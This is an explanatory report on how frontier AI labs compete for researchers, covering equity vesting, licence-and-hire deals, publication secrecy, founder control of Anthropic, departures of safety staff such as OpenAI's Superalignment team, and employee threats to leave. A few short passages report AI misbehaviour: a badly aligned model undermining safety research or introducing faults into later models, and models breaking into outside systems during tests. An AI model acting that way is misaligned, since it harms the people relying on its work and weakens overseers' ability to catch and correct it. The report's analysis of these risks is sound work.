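|---|---|---|
| After 5 months | $0 | $415,000 |
| After 11 months | $0 | $913,000 |
| After 12 months | $996,000 | $996,000 |
| After 30 months | $2,490,000 | $2,490,000 |

With the cliff, staying for the twelfth month is worth almost $1 million. After 30 months, the employee would still forfeit 18,000 shares by leaving, worth about $1.5 million. If the shares were worth $20 each when the employee joined, those 18,000 were worth only $360,000 then. The rise in price has made leaving about four times as expensive, without the employer deciding to pay more.

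A rival can compensate a recruit for the loss, and Microsoft's reported $2 million would cover it. Vesting therefore makes hiring someone away more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It is also less of a deterrent to leaving when the share price falls. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 five days later. In the example, that drop would cut the cost of leaving after 30 months from $2 million to less than $1.5 million.

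Competition for staff has led some developers to shorten or remove the vesting cliff, the time employees must work before they receive any equity. OpenAI cut this wait from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI had made a similar change in the summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI's offers are now more attractive because new recruits no longer risk leaving without equity, but the company has lost its strongest means of keeping people through their first year.

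OpenAI gave a different reason for the change, saying it wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their job before they received any shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). If that fear makes people cautious about ambitious projects, it probably also makes them cautious about criticising a launch. Abolishing the cliff protects only what a new employee has already earned. An employee in the example who loses their job after 30 months for objecting to a release still forfeits about $1.5 million. Some labs have also used departing employees' shares to stop them from criticising the company.

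Shares are worth more to staff who can sell them. A company that is not yet listed on a stock market can arrange private sales, as OpenAI did in October 2025, when current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. These sales let people buy a house without resigning or waiting for a listing, but they may also make them rich enough to leave.

Anthropic's seven founders were the only existing shareholders to sell in its listing, and employees had to wait. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, and these sales make up all the shares that Anthropic lists as coming from existing holders. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer-than-usual lock-ups, periods after a listing in which existing shareholders may not sell. A lock-up gives employees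 less reason to stay than vesting does, because they don't lose the locked-up shares if they resign.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company hires a start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. This is quicker than an acquisition, and the company doesn't take on the start-up's other staff or its debts. The prices below are mostly from press reports.

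| Hiring company and start-up | Date | Reported price | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and part of the research team |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and some researchers |
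| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross and other senior staff |

The Character.AI deal shows that even a very large payment can't guarantee that a researcher will stay. Shazeer had left Google to found the company. The deal brought him back, and he helped to lead Gemini, but less than two years later he went to OpenAI. Google's $2.7 billion also paid for a licence and other researchers. Because Google did not buy the company, it may have been less able to use California's exception that allows non-compete agreements with people who sell a business.

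Regulators worry that these deals have the effect of a merger without the usual review. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it in September 2024 because it did not expect much harm to competition. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but dropped its inquiry after national governments withdrew the requests that had given it power to act. In the United States, the FTC has examined Microsoft's deal and the Justice Department has reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

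When a larger company hires a start-up's leaders, the employees left behind can lose the most. After Google hired Windsurf's leaders, about 250 employees remained at a company without its chief executive. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf within days and let all of their shares vest at once. Without such a purchase, employees' shares may be worth little even though the founders have done well. If recruits come to expect this, start-ups will find it harder to use shares to compete with the labs' salaries.

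### Publication, computing power and internal secrecy

Researchers often want more than money. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that recruits ask for as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. A large share of computing power lets researchers test their own ideas, and few other employers can match it. But colleagues who may have better ideas cannot use the chips that a lab has promised to a star researcher.

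Many researchers also want to publish, because papers give them a reputation outside their company. But Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. The new process made it harder to publish commercially valuable methods or studies that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

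The embargo could be valuable to Google. At the rate of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a lab whose methods were all six months ahead would in effect have 68% more computing power than its rivals. That is an upper limit, because the embargo covers only some papers and rivals find many of the same ideas themselves.

The rules may also have driven people away. Tom Hurd, who founded the data company Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind began to lose more staff relative to the number it hired at about the time it tightened the rules. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

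The effects of the publication rules are hard to separate from those of the move towards products, which happened over the same period. The rules also can't explain why Anthropic became the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, since Anthropic publishes a lot about safety but little about how it makes its models more capable. The rules probably matter more to people who leave to found their own companies, where they can decide what to publish.

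Secrecy also keeps useful information from outsiders. If a lab holds back a paper because it exposes a weakness in a product, customers and independent researchers learn of the weakness later or not at all. Secrecy also limited how far outsiders could check METR's study of Anthropic. A lab can have good reasons to withhold details, especially if they would help someone steal a model, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting for those reasons or to protect its reputation.

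Managers can limit how many people in a lab know a method. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a secret project only with colleagues who also had access to it. A departing employee then has fewer secrets to take to a rival, but people on other projects can't help or point out mistakes.

Limiting who knows a method also makes each person who knows it harder to replace. Suppose each employee has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If only two people know a method, the chance that at least one leaves with it is 19%, and the chance that the lab loses both is 1%. If ten people know it, the chance that at least one leaves rises to 65%, but the chance of losing all ten is practically zero. Real departures are not independent, because colleagues often leave together, as Jeff Dean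 and three other senior Google researchers did. A lab is therefore more likely than this calculation suggests to lose a method that only a few close colleagues know.

Labs can reduce that danger by writing down what people know, rotating staff between projects and giving each important job to more than one person. Gemini had four leaders, so Google could put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge when the others left. But shared leadership can slow decisions, and planning for a successor can upset the person in the job. Lin Junyang resigned from Alibaba's Qwen team about two months after the company brought in an experienced researcher from Google DeepMind.

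### Control of Anthropic if its founders leave

Anthropic has set out in unusual detail who will control it as its founders leave. Under its October 2026 prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders gets a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That share has no economic value and is separate from the founders' ordinary shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects a majority of the board.

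Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Five would therefore have to leave before the founders lost control. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. With four founders left and two on each side, public shareholders would in effect decide.

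Anthropic's founders can keep control while giving away most of their wealth. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares when the company filed the prospectus, so together they held about a tenth of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. Investors who thought the founders were running Anthropic badly could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out.

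By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four members were Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The plan determines who appoints the directors, but it can't provide a successor with Dario Amodei's knowledge or his authority among researchers.

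Amodei could harm the company even if he stays. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts his reputation among the prospectus's most striking warnings to investors. Anthropic also has high revenue per employee, which Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts at $6.6 million, compared with $7.2 million at Nvidia. The figure divides the past year's revenue by the latest annual headcount, so it is probably too high for a company that is hiring quickly. It also doesn't show whether a few people matter much more than the rest.

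Anthropic is reducing its need for people by giving more work to Claude, but it tells investors that this creates new risks. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. A badly aligned model could undermine that work or introduce faults into later models, and Anthropic warns that it could lose track of parts of its own operations. Replacing experienced researchers with models would also leave fewer people able to notice these problems.

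### Mission, money and retention

SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, compared retention at four companies among people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The first column of figures, which Jackson reports, is the share still there two years after joining. The second is the annual departure rate this implies, assuming the rate was constant.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent share leaving each year |
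|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Anthropic's advantage over DeepMind is only two percentage points, which would be four people if Anthropic had hired 200 in that period. DeepMind's British noncompetes may also have helped it keep staff, since people are less likely to leave if they can't start their next job for months. The gap with OpenAI and Meta is large enough to need an explanation. However, all these figures end in early 2025, before Meta's hiring campaign and Anthropic's stock-market listing.

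Jackson reports from the same research that moves between the labs also favoured Anthropic. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to one. SignalFire expected some difference because Anthropic was a fashionable new company and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. Zeki's more recent count of hires and departures also favours Anthropic.

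Dario Amodei credits Anthropic's mission with keeping its staff. He refused to match Meta's largest offers because he said doing so would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues, and he argued that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission". According to Amodei, several employees turned Meta down and some would not speak to Mark Zuckerberg, though at least two engineers reportedly did go to Meta. Sam Altman likewise said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, but chief executives have an interest in saying that their staff are loyal.

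Anthropic's staff also had a strong financial reason to stay, but rising share prices don't fully explain the company's retention. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in May 2023 and $61.5 billion in March 2025, so people who left early gave up unvested shares that were rising very fast. OpenAI's value also rose about tenfold, from roughly $29 billion to $300 billion, yet it lost people faster. The attempt to remove Altman happened in the same period, so the difference could reflect that crisis as much as Anthropic's mission. DeepMind kept nearly as many people as Anthropic even though Google's share price rose far less.

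The two motives are hard to separate because Anthropic selects people partly for their commitment. Fore, citing Axios, reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Others can work out which answer Anthropic wants, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching. The question has therefore probably become less useful as the rewards for passing have grown. Amodei has reportedly worried that the money makes it harder to keep people who care about the mission.

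The listing will be a better test of Amodei's explanation. Once their lock-ups end, long-serving employees will be able to sell vested shares worth millions, and those with little left to vest will have much less financial reason to stay. If they leave at about the old rate, that would support his explanation. If many more resign, that would suggest people had stayed for the money, though some committed staff might also leave to spend their new wealth on safety work elsewhere.

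## What happens to safety work when the people who do it change employers?

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Less than a year later both of its leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. The team's published methods remained available, and some of its researchers continued the work elsewhere. But the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it computing power.

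### The Superalignment team

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave a team four years to solve this problem for superintelligent systems and named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as co-leaders. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. To check that system, they would use other AI systems to help judge answers that people found hard to assess. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether their tests caught them.

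OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to that. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

Even if kept in full, the promise would have mattered less over time, because it covered only the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for new AI capacity worldwide, the promised amount would equal 8% of the total after one year and about 0.5% after four.

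The team could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but executives usually refused. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to change that. He voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, and another said the team had been short of chips from the start, which could both be true. If the five are right, Sutskever's absence began to hurt the team about six months before he resigned, and measuring the damage only from his resignation would miss much of it.

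Leike resigned within days of Sutskever, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold their work into its broader research. Leike joined Anthropic, as did the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who also wanted to concentrate on safety, according to Fortune (2024).

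More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were still there in August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that people were "sort of individually giving up". His estimate implies that about 14 of the 30 left. At 18% a year, the rate SignalFire's figures imply for people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023, about four would have left in eight months.

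Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had found similar work on other teams, so closing Superalignment did not end all of its research. Altman and Greg Brockman announced that OpenAI would focus more on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Testing is a reasonable use of safety staff, since a lab has to find faults before it can fix them. But OpenAI had created Superalignment because it expected current methods to fail on much more capable systems, and testing today's models does not solve that problem.

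### Later team closures

OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other groups.

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 and moved its seven staff to other teams |
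| Preparedness | Assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Some of these closures set back safety work more than others. Gizmodo describes Mission Alignment as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a purpose much broader than technical research. Closing a team of seven with that purpose probably had little effect on OpenAI's ability to find faults in its models. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

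The dispute over whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team is partly about wording. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI does not dispute that the work is divided by subject. Each subject now has an expert in charge, but some dangers span more than one. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at working unsupervised could still be dangerous because it can do both. Constantin argues that no single team now has a view of all the risks. Jain could provide that view, but the arrangement would then depend heavily on her.

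Jain had held her post for only a few weeks. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left in July 2026 after a reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years earlier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

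Putting safety and research under one manager should help safety staff learn of a risky training run early. But it also makes that manager responsible for both speed and caution, so the board may never hear about a conflict between the two goals.

Some safety leaders have changed jobs within the same company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up running Preparedness at OpenAI to become an intern on a healthcare team there, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. His successors could still ask him for advice, but he no longer had a say over releases.

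### Where safety staff go

Safety staff have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage and joined Anthropic in January 2026. The next month OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness. But engineers in general have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic much more often than the reverse, and safety staff have more reason than most to prefer a company that advertises its caution.

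Others have left to evaluate the labs from outside. Brundage founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Beth Barnes also worked at OpenAI before founding METR. An outside evaluator can apply the same skill to several labs' models, which an employee of one lab can't do. However, evaluators see only what the labs show them and usually can't stop a release.

A safety researcher's departure is not always a permanent loss to the lab. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether a model could threaten the people who made it. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a member of its non-profit board, bringing knowledge of government and outside testing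 that someone who had stayed at OpenAI would probably lack.

Nobody publishes a count of each lab's safety staff or tracks them from job to job. Kokotajlo's figures are one former colleague's estimate. The published SignalFire and Zeki figures do not separate safety staff from other employees, and Zeki leaves out managers, who are most likely to decide whether to delay a release. Reporters also follow OpenAI closely, so its long list of reported departures doesn't show that other labs keep their safety staff better. It is also unclear who counts as safety staff, because an engineer who builds monitoring tools may spend as much time on safety as someone with "safety" in their title.

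### What a lab loses

Technical skill is probably the easiest loss to repair, because the lab can hire someone else and keep using methods its former staff have published. While he was at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Labs kept using the method after he left. Before OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, the team published its experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Any lab with suitable models and competent staff can repeat, check and improve such work without the original researchers.

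Knowledge of the lab's own systems is harder to replace. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Someone with that experience may remember which tests gave unreliable results, or which warnings later turned out to matter. Much of this would be little use to a new employer with different models and tests, so it may be lost when the person leaves. A capability researcher who moves to a rival, by contrast, may give the new employer much of what the old lab loses.

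Rapid growth makes the problem worse. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI's research and engineering staff nearly doubled in 2025. If a company doubles in size every year, at least 91% of its staff will have joined within the past three and a half years, even if nobody has left.

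When someone who could delay a release leaves, their successor may not have that authority in practice. Executives accepted a "no" because they trusted the person who left, and that trust does not pass to the successor with the job title.

Written rules preserve some of this authority. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on his departure. The framework still applies without him, but someone has to decide whether an unclear test result means a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

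Safety staff also help outsiders trust a lab, because evaluators need someone inside who will answer difficult questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored.

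OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that the company gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted fairly. Either way, the people they worked with at METR and other labs have lost a contact. Unless OpenAI explains clearly what its staff may share, those who remain have good reason to tell evaluators less.

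### One careful lab or several

If safety staff keep moving to the lab they consider most careful, that lab may become safer while the others become more dangerous. An invented example shows when this would lower the total risk. Suppose labs A and B have 20 safety researchers between them, and A is the more cautious. Each lab would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with no safety staff. Every ten researchers at a lab halve its chance, so a lab with all 20 would have a 5% chance. The table gives the chance that at least one lab causes a catastrophe, first on these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

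| Assumption | All 20 at lab A | Ten at each lab |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten researchers halve their lab's risk | 24% | 19% |
| A team of fewer than 15 achieves nothing | 24% | 36% |
| A team of 20 publishes methods that also halve the other lab's risk | 14.5% | 19% |
| Lab B's managers ignore its safety staff | 24% | 28% |

Spreading researchers across labs is better in the basic case because the first ten at a lab remove more risk than the next ten. The second ten at A cut the risk there from 10% to 5%, but at B they would have cut it from 20% to 10%. Concentrating them in one lab is better if useful research needs a large team, if other labs adopt what that team publishes, or if the less cautious lab would have ignored its safety staff.

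The answer changes again if, as *Racing to the precipice* assumes, only the first lab to build a very powerful AI can cause a disaster. With ten researchers at each lab, the risk is 10% whichever lab wins. With all 20 at A, the risk is 5% if A wins and 20% if B does. Putting them all at A therefore lowers the risk only if A has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level in late 2026, so it would be hard to be that confident that either one will win.

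How safety staff should be divided among labs depends on the work they do. One strong team can do basic alignment research for every lab if it publishes its results and the others use them. But each lab needs its own people to test its models, investigate strange behaviour and argue against a risky release, because a competitor's team can't do that for it.

Departures can also change the opinions of those who remain. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. Each worried person who leaves makes the worry seem more unusual, which could push others who share it to leave. A careful lab faces a similar danger if its safety staff all share the same assumptions, since nobody may notice when one is wrong.

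Events in 2026 give little support to the idea that attracting safety staff is enough to prevent incidents. Anthropic had recruited Leike and Schulman (Schulman later left for Thinking Machines) and had a strong reputation for safety research. Its models still broke into outside systems during tests that summer, as OpenAI's did. The cases are too few to show that the staff made no difference, and Anthropic might have had worse incidents without them.

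### Does joining a lab restrain it or help it compete?

People who worry about AI often join frontier labs because they need access to the most capable models to study them. They may also hope to persuade their managers to be careful. Critics reply that these employees mostly help the lab compete, and that safety research itself can make models more capable or easier to sell.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the critics' best example. Christiano and his co-authors, who included Leike and Dario Amodei, presented it in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn language models into assistants that people would pay for. It also made the models less likely to produce harmful answers, so its effects on safety and on competition are hard to separate.

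Some safety-minded people have also worked directly on making models more capable. Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he left to co-found Anthropic. The journalist Karen Hao writes that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. A lead gained this way gives more time for safety work only if rivals do not speed up in response. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Hao reports that this increased interest in large language models at Google, DeepMind and Meta.

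Hao also describes a safety researcher who took a capability idea to a rival. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and soon circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after seeing GPT-3. GPT-3 probably influenced that decision more than the memo did, which fits how rivals later reacted to OpenAI's reasoning models.

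Defenders of joining a lab answer that someone who cared less about safety would otherwise take the job. The strength of this answer depends on the replacement. In the earlier race example, the leader is ahead by 0.6, enmity is 1 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If a safety-minded researcher worth 0.1 joins the lab in second place, the lead falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%. If the researcher refuses and the lab instead hires someone worth 0.08 who would otherwise have worked outside the field, the risk rises to 48%.

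Taking the job therefore adds only two points of risk, and a little influence over the lab's safety decisions might offset that. But if the best available replacement were worth only 0.02, taking the job would add eight points. So the argument that somebody else would do the work is stronger for an ordinary engineer than for an exceptional one. But an exceptional researcher may also have much more influence over how careful the lab is, so the calculation doesn't show that such people should stay away.

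If several equally capable and committed people want a safety job, the one who gets it adds little by accepting. But when someone resigns because the lab ignored their warnings, people who share those worries may not apply for the vacancy, and managers may prefer a candidate who is easier to work with. The replacement could be just as skilled and still object less often.

The hardest part of the dispute to settle is how much insiders can restrain a lab. OpenAI's Superalignment team had the company's chief scientist and a public promise behind it but still could not get the chips it wanted. But safety staff wrote the policies that labs now follow, and outsiders rarely learn when someone quietly delays a release. Kokotajlo said he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI but should have left sooner. If fears of AI threatening humanity are overhyped, as researchers such as Andrew Ng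 and Fei-Fei Li believed in 2024, the question matters much less.

Christiano's return to OpenAI avoids part of the problem, because his job is to oversee safety, not to improve the company's models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. His reputation may still reassure customers and recruits, whether or not he changes anything.

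### AI agents as alignment researchers

The Superalignment team hoped that AI would eventually do most alignment research, and by 2026 it could do some of it. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described experiments at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

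This is strong evidence that agents can replace some of the work a lab loses when safety researchers leave. It applies most clearly to problems that are already defined and measurable. People at the labs must still notice new dangers, decide which ones matter and check that a better score means a safer model. The largest models may also have faults that small ones do not.

Agents have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models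 scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The human score shows that the experts' labels are an imperfect standard, since people often disagree about which proposal is better. A model that rejected a fashionable idea for good reasons would lose points. But these results don't suggest that agents could take over if a lab lost the people who choose its safety research.

Automation would also make computing power more important. Superalignment had about 25 people and too few chips for its more ambitious ideas. A lab that relied on thousands of agents for safety research would need far more chips, and someone would still have to compete with product and capability teams to get them. Agents can't supply that person's authority, because an executive who overrules a respected researcher may lose the researcher but does not run that risk with an agent.

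AI agents could make it less important where safety researchers work. A lab that struggles to recruit researchers could rent a competitor's model and have it work on known faults. For problems that agents can already handle, the main constraint would then be whether the lab was willing to pay for the work.

### Safeguards that outlast individuals

A lab can reduce its dependence on particular people by writing down its release criteria before it has a model to release. Good criteria specify the test, the result that would stop a launch, who decides, and what happens if the result is unclear. The last of these matters because Anthropic's long biology trial ended ambiguously. If the default is to wait, safety staff don't have to win an argument each time. OpenAI's promise of computing power to Superalignment lacked this detail, so the team had no agreed figure to point to when executives turned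 down its requests.

A company can rewrite its criteria, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. It could make weakening them harder by requiring board approval and publishing the change before the next release. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve certain risk reports, which is a step toward this.

Naming deputies in advance helps a company handle sudden departures. A deputy who already sits in on release decisions and sees the same test results as their boss can take over without weeks of preparation. OpenAI could name Jain interim head of safety systems at once because she already led safety teams. But deputies are a poor safeguard if they are likely to leave for the same reason as their boss. Sutskever and Leike led Superalignment together and resigned within days of each other. A deputy from another part of the company would be more likely to stay, though they might know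 less about the work.

A board committee can keep the power to stop a release even when safety staff leave. Сизов reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether the company releases new models. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Christiano is now a member. Its members don't depend on OpenAI's research managers for their positions, but they need staff to tell them what is wrong. A committee that hears only from the executive responsible for both research and safety might approve a launch without learning that anyone had objected.

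Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors. These auditors can keep their own records of a lab's tests, incidents and promises, which would preserve some of the knowledge otherwise lost when an employee leaves. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and audits could supply some of that evidence. But a lab that pays its auditor and chooses what the auditor may see can still hide a problem, and auditors recruit from the same small group of experts as the labs.

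Audits would also work better if they did not depend on one helpful employee. A contract could give the auditor direct access to test results, state in advance what staff may discuss, and require the lab to report when a senior safety employee leaves or changes jobs. The auditor could then promptly interview that person about unresolved risks.

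## Can employees make developers safer by leaving or threatening to leave?

Researchers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave unless their employer changes course, or they can leave and publicly explain why. The most powerful threat so far came in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff said they would leave, forcing out most of the board and bringing back the chief executive it had dismissed. Protests about safety have since changed exit contracts and drawn public agreement from chief executives, but there is little evidence that these protests have changed how fast labs train more capable models.

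### Bargaining power and its limits

A lab that cares only about its own progress should give in when losing the staff would slow it more than meeting their demand. Suppose researchers demand a three-month delay, which would set the lab back 3.5 points on the Epoch index if it gains 14 points a year. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 equally productive researchers, losing one well-connected person cut research output by about 0.5%, or 0.07 points over a year. About 50 such people would have to leave for the lab to lose as much in a year as it would from the delay. If the lab could replace them all within six months, about 100 would have to leave. If they joined a close rival, fewer might be enough.

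One employee's threat to leave has little influence on a developer unless that employee directs many others' work. A group has more influence, but acting together is difficult because colleagues disagree about how dangerous the models are, and each risks losing unvested shares without knowing how many others will follow. They can reduce that risk by promising to leave only if enough colleagues do the same.

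Employees' threats to leave are more believable when rivals are ready to hire them, but the same rivals limit how much those threats can do for safety. If 50 researchers leave a careless lab for an equally careless competitor, the same people are still in the race. Someone who objects to every frontier lab has to give up frontier work altogether.

People choosing between job offers also have some influence. Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

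### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. The board gave the staff almost no details, so few of them could judge whether the decision was right.

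On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company, which was OpenAI's largest investor. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

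The staff had unusual advantages. Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together and keep working on similar models, with the same leader and plenty of computing power. The board could also have met their demand in a day. Nobody knows how many would have left, and Business Insider later reported that many did not want to work at Microsoft. But the board could not safely assume they were bluffing, because the company could not have pursued its mission without researchers.

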